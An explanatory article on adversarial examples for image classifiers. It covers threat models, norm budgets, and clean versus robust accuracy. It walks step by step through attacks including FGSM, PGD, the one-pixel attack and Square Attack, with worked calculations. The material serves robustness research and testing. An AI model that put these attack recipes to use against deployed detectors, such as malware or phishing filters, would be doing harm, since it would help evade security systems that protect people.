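# Adversarial examples: perturbing inputs to test and harden neural networks

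## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network get it wrong. The change is usually too small to alter a person's answer. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph of a cat "dog" after each of the photograph's colour values is shifted by a barely visible amount. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases against spam filters to 2004 and credits two groups with independently finding an effective way to make such inputs for neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since made them for images, sound, video, text and malware. They use them to find where a network fails and to harden it by training it on the inputs it gets wrong.

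### From an image to a loss

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Most experiments in this field use images from three labelled collections. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey values (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a far larger collection of web photographs and the basis of the yearly contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Its 2010 competition version has 1,000 classes and roughly 1.3 million training images, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012).

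CIFAR-10, a dataset made by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, stores each 32 by 32 pixel image as 3,072 bytes. The first 1,024 bytes are the pixels' red values, the next 1,024 are green, and the last 1,024 are blue. Each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these by 255, so the image becomes a list x of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1.

The network passes x through layers of arithmetic whose constants, the weights (written θ), come from training. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. The resulting scores, called soft labels, are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest score. For example, if a network with three classes produces logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for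 frog, the soft labels are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and C(x) is cat.

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, given the correct class y. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the soft label for the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.35. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 2.4, 2.6 and 0, the soft label for cat drops to 0.433, the loss rises to 0.84 and the classifier's answer changes to dog.

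An attacker uses a gradient, which is a list of slopes, much as training does, but adjusts the image while the weights stay fixed instead of adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input contains one slope for each of the 3,072 values in the image. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly and the others stayed the same. If the slope at some green value is +2, raising that value by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss; if the slope is −2, lowering the value by 0.01 has the same effect. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of each slope multiplied by the change in its value. This estimate gets less accurate as δ grows, so many attacks take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

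### The formal definition

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust networks, define a successful perturbation by two conditions. For an image x with correct class y, and a perturbation budget ε, δ succeeds if

C(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ, and the subscript p identifies the norm used. The altered image x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. In many papers, though not all, the network must also classify the original x correctly.

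This definition assumes that a change below the budget ε does not alter the true class, so it does not include a human observer to judge the class. Croce and colleagues use budgets from the literature that researchers chose with this assumption in mind.

The definition covers an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and needs C(x + δ) = t. On ImageNet, 999 classes count as success for an untargeted attack but only one does for a targeted attack, so their success rates are not comparable. Targeted success rates also depend on how t is chosen. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

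A threat model states the conditions under which someone claims a network is robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal can be narrower than causing any error. For example, a malware maker wants the detector to classify a malicious file as harmless, and has no use for the opposite mistake. The perturbation budget is part of the attacker's capabilities.

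White-box and black-box attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the weights but may still be able to send images to the network and see its output, which can be a probability for every class or only the top class. NIST calls intermediate cases "grey-box", such as when the attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

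Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption, under which the attacker has the model's weights, although few real attackers do. They cite a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century, which is to assume that the enemy knows how the mechanism works, because designs leak. A white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can, so robustness against every white-box attack implies robustness against every black-box attack, but not the reverse.

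### Norms and budgets

Most papers use one of three norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed. Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a change to all three colours of one pixel counts once.

If we raise one red value in a CIFAR-10 image by 3 levels out of 255 and lower one blue value elsewhere by 4, the L∞ norm of the change is 4/255, or 0.016. The L2 norm is 5/255, or 0.020, since 3² + 4² = 5². The L0 norm is 2. The norms can differ much more for other changes.

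| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, by 3 and 4 levels | 0.016 | 0.020 | 2 |
| All 3,072 values, by 8 levels each | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One value, from 0 to 255 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle row matches the most common budget in the field, an L∞ budget of 8/255. If values are stored as 0 to 255, the attacker may change all of them at once, each by up to 8 levels in either direction, or about 3 per cent of the full range. A value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, because values cannot fall below zero. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and a smaller budget of 4/255 for ImageNet.

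The RobustBench budget for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and the change in the middle row is more than three times that size. Conversely, changing a single value by 100 levels has an L2 norm of 0.39, which fits the L2 budget but far exceeds the L∞ budget of 8/255. A claim of robustness therefore means little without its norm and ε. According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker who breaks an L2 claim with a perturbation that only an L∞ budget would allow has learned something useful about the network but has not refuted the claim.

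None of these norms matches human vision. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many of its pixel values by large amounts, but hardly anyone would notice. Real attackers don't keep to a norm bound either. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-based threat model is "highly limited", but defend it because it is exact enough to test and because a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. Passing the test does not show that a network would withstand such an attacker.

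### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines true robust accuracy, for the L∞ case, as the share of test images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every perturbation δ within the budget.

Nobody can check every δ. At 8/255 each value has up to 17 permitted whole-number settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image can have as many as 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid checking every version, but Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run an attack and report the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.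 Papers usually call this figure robust accuracy.

Finding a δ that works proves that the image is not robust, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is robust, because the attack may have missed one. The table illustrates this with ten test images. A tick means that the network still answers correctly.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
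| Unaltered | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 90% |
| After attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| After attack B | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 50% |
| After the better of A and B | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 40% |
| For every permitted δ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 30% |

A researcher who ran only attack A would report a robust accuracy of 60 per cent. Attack B is stronger overall but misses image 2, which A breaks, so using both attacks lowers the figure to 40 per cent. Image 4 has a working perturbation that neither attack found, so the true figure is 30 per cent. Each attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for these images. A better attack can lower that bound, but not below the true value.

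The practical advice in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) follows the fourth row: run many attacks and score each image by the attack that does best against it. AutoAttack, the standard test behind RobustBench, works this way. It runs four attacks in sequence, three white-box and one black-box, and gives each only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) applied AutoAttack to more than 50 networks from 35 published defences and almost always found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The original figures were upper bounds, often loose ones. AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds, so Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks, which researchers design for the particular defence under test.

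Certified robustness is a lower bound, and it requires a proof that no permitted δ changes the network's answer. The network's true robustness lies between this bound and the upper bound. The gap is often wide because proof methods tend to underestimate robustness.

### Worst case and random noise

Adding random noise to an image many times and counting the errors is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure. An attacker can search directly for the failure instead of sampling at random.

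Random noise must be much larger than a worst-case perturbation to change a network's answer, because the input space has many dimensions. An input x is a point in a space with d dimensions, one per input value. If the decision boundary, beyond which the answer changes, is nearly flat and lies at a distance r from x, the shortest perturbation that crosses it is perpendicular to it and has length r. When d is large, a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length points towards it. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation, or about 55 times as long for CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072.

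In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that, for flat decision boundaries, random noise must typically be larger than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of order √d to change the classification, where d is the number of input dimensions. They extended the result to gently curved boundaries. In their ImageNet example, where a cauliflower becomes an artichoke, the factor is about 400, and only the random noise is visible. They also studied an attacker who can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions, and predicted a factor of √(d/m). If m is one hundredth of d, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times the minimum. In tests on four networks, with subspaces as small as that, the average measured factor was within 10 per cent of the prediction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the bounds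 to other kinds of random noise and again finds a typical gap of order √d.

A network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a much smaller, carefully chosen change. RobustBench keeps separate leaderboards for common corruptions, which are changes that can occur naturally in images. These leaderboards score models by average accuracy, without an attacker, so a model that scores well may still have a robust accuracy near zero.

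### Probing and hardening

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put both uses of adversarial examples into one expression. With S for the set of permitted perturbations and L for the loss, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average, over images x with classes y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization tests the network by holding the weights θ fixed and searching for the permitted δ that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, training hardens the network by adjusting θ to keep the loss low even on the perturbed images. Because the minimization contains the maximization, this kind of training, called adversarial training, requires attacking the network repeatedly as it learns.

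Testing a network and claiming to have hardened it require different evidence. One working δ is enough to show that a network fails. A claim of robustness means that no such δ exists for the images that survived the attacks, and usually the only evidence for it is that those attacks failed. Training has the same problem, because the attack used to approximate the inner maximum may not find the highest loss. A network trained against a weak attack may learn to resist that attack but remain vulnerable to stronger ones.

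## The panda image and the fast gradient sign method

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a network can classify a photograph correctly but misclassify a near-copy of it, contrary to what most researchers had assumed. The paper also introduced the term "adversarial examples".

They treated the search for an exception as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong class t, the task is to find the perturbation δ with the smallest L2 norm for which C(x + δ) = t and x + δ is still a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a sum instead:

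c · ‖δ‖ + L(θ, x + δ, t).

The first term grows with the size of the perturbation. The second is the loss for class t, which falls as the network becomes more confident in t. The constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues searched for a value of c that gave a small perturbation but still produced the wrong class. For each value, they ran L-BFGS, a standard routine that approaches a minimum in many steps, using the gradient and an estimate of how it changes.

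The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. One of these networks, the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet, labelled all the altered images in the paper's illustration "ostrich", and the average distortion across 64 examples was 0.0065. Distortion is the root-mean-square change per input value, so this is less than 2 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale.

On MNIST, they measured how much distortion was needed to reduce a network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Weight decay, in the table, is a penalty on large weights during training.

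| Classifier | Test error on unaltered digits | Average distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, light weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, heavy weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

Random noise reduced accuracy far less. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large as these distortions, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly. Other networks also misclassified many of the adversarial digits made for this one.

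Szegedy and colleagues could only guess at the cause. They suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets" of the input space, so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that there is one near every image, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated this comparison with a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative and is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, but there is a rational number as close as you like to each test number. Tanay and Griffin point out that the comparison doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

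### Deriving the one-step attack

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long search with a single step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows from the slope-by-slope estimate of the loss in the previous section. Writing gᵢ for the slope at input value i, we have

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

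The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible with an L∞ budget of ε, so each δᵢ must lie between −ε and +ε. The budget limits each value separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε. If it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the term contributes ε times the size of gᵢ. Together these choices give

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)),

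where ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and sign replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0.

Suppose an image has three values with slopes of 2, −0.5 and 0.1, and ε is 0.01. FGSM changes the values by +0.01, −0.01 and +0.01, which raises the estimated loss by 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.026. Changing the values in proportion to their slopes, with a largest change of 0.01, would raise it by only about 0.021, because the second and third values would change by much less than 0.01. The proportional change is best when the limit is on the L2 norm of the perturbation, which is why Tanay and Griffin use it.

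The attacker clips any value that the step pushes outside the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target class t and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it, which lowers that loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that FGSM needs only one backward pass through the network, the calculation that produces the gradient. This makes FGSM fast enough to use on every image in a training set, which adversarial training requires.

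### The panda and the error rates

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the method with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence (a soft label of 0.577). They added an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007. The new image looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The perturbation alone looks like coloured static when enlarged, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2 per cent confidence. The cross-entropy loss for "panda" rose from 0.55 on the original image to at least 4.96 on the new one.

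The budget of 0.007 is measured on GoogLeNet's input scale, where it is about one colour level out of 255, or roughly an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. This change is too small to save in an ordinary image file. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the attack altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and that rounding them to the 8 bits of a normal image gives back the original panda. The example therefore shows how sensitive the network is, but an attacker who could only submit image files would need a somewhat larger change.

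On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. Changes of this size are easy to see but leave the digits readable. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent in its wrong answers. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4 per cent with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

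### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the cause was the opposite of strange, highly curved pockets: networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. Take a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values, let every weight have a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing one value by ε moves the score by only 0.0003. If the attacker matches the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, all the contributions add up, and the score moves by

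3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.017. This is smaller than the aligned change by a factor of √d, here about 55, the same factor that separates random noise from a worst-case perturbation. If the score is the cat logit minus the dog logit, and cat leads by 0.9, the aligned change switches the answer to dog, while a random change almost never does.

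The change in score from an aligned perturbation grows in proportion to the number of input values, while the perturbation's L∞ norm stays at ε. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its score would change by about 47 with the same weights and budget. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough values.

Designers make neural networks nearly linear over short distances because such networks are easier to train. Many common units output a weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from them is made of linear pieces. Goodfellow and colleagues checked for this near-linearity by moving an image of a 4 further and further along the FGSM direction. The ten logits of a maxout network changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. The adversarial examples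 therefore filled a broad region, and the direction of the change mattered more than the exact point it reached. This also helps explain why adversarial examples carry over between networks, if networks trained on the same task learn similar weights.

A comparison with a less linear model supports the argument. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds strongly to inputs near certain stored points, and its response fades with distance in every direction. At a budget of 0.25, a simple RBF network still got 55.4 per cent of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. When given random noise, which contains no digit, the maxout network assigned 98.35 per cent of the images to some digit with more than 50 per cent confidence, while the RBF network did so for none. However, RBF networks generalise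 poorly, so they are not a practical replacement.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two rival explanations for adversarial examples. The first was that each network makes its own peculiar errors, which averaging several networks should remove. But an average of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the digits when the attack targeted the whole group. The second was that networks fail because they learn to separate classes without learning what real digits look like, so a model trained to represent the digits themselves should resist attack. The one they tried misclassified 97.5 per cent of the adversarial digits.

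### Projected gradient descent

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that FGSM produced error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 levels. A sixteenfold larger budget changed the error rate by only about 6 percentage points, so a single large step used the larger budget inefficiently.

The remedy is to take several short steps with a fresh gradient for each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced this as the basic iterative method in 2016, according to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point and made the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), their standard attack. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

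1. Choose a random starting image x⁰ within the budget, by shifting each value of x by a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xᵗ.
3. Add a small step of size α in the direction of the signs: xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)).
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value more than ε from its original moves to the nearest permitted value, and any value outside the valid range moves to the edge of that range.
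5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then, if there is time, start again from another random point and keep the best result.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing, because the attack increases the loss by descending on its negative. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 8 levels, in steps of 2. A value of 120 can therefore rise to at most 128. If the attack starts it at 125 and the slope stays positive, the first step moves it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection returns to 128. If the slope has turned negative by then because other values have changed, the next step moves it back to 126.

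FGSM cannot make that last correction. Suppose an image has just two values, which change by uε and vε, with u and v between −1 and 1. If the loss rises by 2u + v − 3uv, both slopes are positive at the original image, so FGSM moves straight to u = 1, v = 1. Based on those slopes, the loss should rise by 3, but it actually rises by 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The table shows PGD on the same example, starting from the original image instead of a random point and moving in steps of 0.25.

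| Step | u | v | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

After step 2, the slope for v has become negative, so PGD reverses the direction in which it moves v. From step 5 on, the projection holds u at 1, and the attack ends at the highest loss the budget allows. Starting from u = −0.8, v = 0.8, the same steps would instead lead to u = −1, v = 1, where the loss rises by only 2 and PGD gets stuck because both slopes point outside the budget. Restarts from other random points reduce the risk of ending at such a point.

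Real networks have many such local peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images, and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that an isolated higher peak could exist. Some of the perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

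The extra steps of PGD may matter little against an undefended network. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", FGSM alone cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network from 99.2 to 6.4 per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.3. PGD lowered accuracy further than FGSM on networks hardened by adversarial training. The hardened CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1 per cent accuracy after FGSM, 50.0 per cent after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent after 20. The hardened MNIST network kept 95.6 per cent after FGSM and 89.3 per cent after PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

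Researchers still use PGD to test new defences. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) ran it on a CIFAR-10 network built from coupled oscillators, with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from 79.80 per cent after 10 steps to 76.10 per cent after 100. But perturbations made with PGD on a different, ordinary network lowered it to 70.59 per cent, so direct PGD had missed many errors within the budget, even with 100 steps and 5 restarts.

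### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin accept that linear models can have adversarial examples but deny that linearity explains them. They first object that the score, like the aligned change, grows with the number of input values. In the example above, if every weight is +0.01 and the average input value is 0.5, the score is about 15 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 753 for the larger image. The aligned change is 6.3 per cent of the score in both cases.

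They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first on MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Making them misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones, which is nearly the same change per pixel. The second classifier was therefore no easier to fool, despite having 51 times as many inputs. But the enlargement mostly filled in pixels between existing ones, so the new values added little information. If the added values vary independently and their weights have mixed signs, their contributions to the score largely cancel out, and the change from a perturbation aligned with the weights grows relative to the score as inputs are added. The objection still shows that a large number of inputs does not by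 itself make a classifier easy to fool.

Tanay and Griffin's second objection is that a linear classifier can be free of adversarial examples. They made images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black past mid-grey towards white, and a person would then change their answer as well. They call the example "very artificial", but it shows that the linear account doesn't predict which classifiers will be vulnerable.

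They also argue that linear models and deep networks fail in different ways. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is visible and resembles an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the panda perturbation looks like noise. Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST measurements weaken this contrast, because fooling the lightly penalised linear classifier took almost the same distortion as fooling the networks with hidden layers. Part of the difference may come from the images rather than the type of classifier.

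Tanay and Griffin propose "boundary tilting" as an explanation instead of linearity. Real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible inputs. A decision boundary has to cut the sheet between the classes, but the training images hardly constrain the angle of the cut. A boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet can still separate the classes, but a small change that moves an image off the sheet can then push it across the boundary. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting, and found that stronger penalties on the weights of linear classifiers reduced it. The table from Szegedy and colleagues is consistent with this. Heavy weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to cause misclassification, from 0.062 to 0.14, though it also raised the test error from 7.4 to 20 per cent. According to a later account, overfitting is not the main cause, and networks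 respond to patterns that people overlook but that do predict the class.

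## Changing one pixel: attacks that see only a network's outputs

FGSM and PGD need the network's weights. An attacker who can only submit images and read the outputs has to search by trial and error. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) showed that this search can succeed even when the attacker changes only one pixel.

The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel to any colour, rather than changing every value slightly. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. The attack tries at most about 40,000 of them.

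### Evolving a pixel

The attack describes each candidate change by five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. It starts with 400 candidates with random positions and colours. For each one, it changes the pixel, submits the image and reads the soft label for the attacker's target class. A higher soft label means a better candidate.

A method called differential evolution then improves the candidates. For each existing candidate, the parent, it picks three candidates a, b and c at random and makes a child:

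child = a + 0.5 · (b − c).

The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, which must be a slip. With a plus, three candidates at the centre of the image would produce a child in its far corner. Here is one child worked out with the minus sign:

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 8 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| b | 20 | 14 | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| c | 16 | 18 | 120 | 60 | 80 |
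| Child | 14 | 6 | 230 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants a cat classified as a dog. The child replaces its parent only if its pixel gives "dog" a higher soft label, such as 0.19 against the parent's 0.12. Each child competes only with its own parent, so one good candidate cannot quickly replace all the others, and the search keeps exploring several parts of the image. As the candidates get closer together, b − c shrinks and the search takes smaller steps.

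The attack repeats this for up to 100 generations of 400 children each. For the untargeted attack on ImageNet, Su and colleagues instead looked for the pixel that most reduced the soft label for the correct class. Neither version needs a gradient, so the method also works on classifiers that don't have one.

### How many images fell

The table gives the share of images for which the untargeted attack succeeded.

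| Network | Kaggle CIFAR-10 | Original CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% | – |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% | – |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | – |
| AlexNet | – | – | 16.04% |

The first column uses a version of the test set from Kaggle, a data-science competition site, in which some images are rotated, blurred or clipped, or contain bad pixels. That experiment also included images the networks already misclassified. For the original CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, so the second column is the better guide to robustness. Surveys often repeat the higher figures, though. For example, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* quotes 70.97 per cent, from an early version of Su and colleagues' paper.

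Targeted attacks on the original images succeeded only 3.56 to 6 per cent of the time. Success depended heavily on the pair of classes. Changing one pixel often made a network classify a cat as a dog, but hardly ever as a car.

Trying random pixels in random colours also worked surprisingly well. On the Kaggle images, it fooled the all-convolutional network 49.70 per cent of the time, Network in Network 41.72 per cent and VGG16 15.57 per cent. Pixels that change the answer must therefore be common for the first two networks. It is less clear how much differential evolution adds, because the paper's figure for random tries per image is 100 in one sentence and 80,000 in another.

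### What a one-pixel failure shows

A one-pixel failure shows that a network's answer can depend on a single dot that a person would ignore. Su and colleagues took such failures as evidence that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's explanation, in which many tiny changes add up, isn't needed. In the linear example from the previous section, changing all three values of one pixel by half their range would move the score by only 0.015, far less than the 0.9 by which "cat" led "dog". A network that fails on one pixel must be far more sensitive to that pixel than the linear model is, or the image must already lie very close to the decision boundary. One-pixel failures don't refute the explanation for the panda, though, because every value in that image changed slightly.

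The attack changes only one pixel, but it changes that pixel a lot. On the Kaggle images, the pixel moved by an average of 123 to 145 levels per colour, compared with 8 levels under the usual L∞ limit. A change this large can be visible as a bright dot in a 32 by 32 image. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) spread the change over five pixels and needed an average of only about 19 levels per colour.

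The CIFAR-10 figures do not apply to ordinary photographs. One pixel is about 0.1 per cent of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.002 per cent of the 227 by 227 images that Su and colleagues gave to AlexNet. They tested 150 of these images, and AlexNet's average confidence in its wrong answers was 22.91 per cent. They allowed the attack no more tries than on CIFAR-10, although each image had 50 times as many pixels to search, so a longer attack might have fooled AlexNet more often.

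Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and criticised the field for overusing "toy benchmarks". They explained that each pixel carries more of the meaning in a low-resolution image. Yet they claimed in their abstract that one pixel can "reliably" cause confident errors, a much stronger claim than the ImageNet result supports.

### Fewer queries, or only a label

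The one-pixel attack needed an average of 12,400 to 20,000 queries per image on the Kaggle set. An attacker who may change every pixel slightly needs far fewer. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced Square Attack, which also uses the network's scores and no gradient. It begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour by ε, the maximum allowed change. It then picks a square at random and sets each colour's change to either +ε or −ε throughout the square. The attack keeps the square if the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class shrinks, and otherwise tries another. On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and end about 3 pixels wide.

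The shape matters because many image networks apply small square filters across the picture, and a compact square completely fills more of these filters than scattered pixels do. In a test on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, attacks using squares needed an average of 73 queries, while attacks using the same number of scattered pixels needed 339. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels, Square Attack fooled three undefended ImageNet networks on at least 99.7 per cent of the images. On one of them, a version of VGG16, the median number of queries was one, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks.

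Random search can also expose failures that gradient-based attacks miss. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened against L∞ attacks, using an L2 budget of 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left a robust accuracy of 36.0 per cent, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4 per cent. A black-box attack is therefore useful even to a researcher who has the weights, and AutoAttack includes Square Attack as its black-box component.

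Some systems return only the final label. A small change to the image usually leaves that label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) avoids this problem by working at the decision boundary, where small changes do alter the label.

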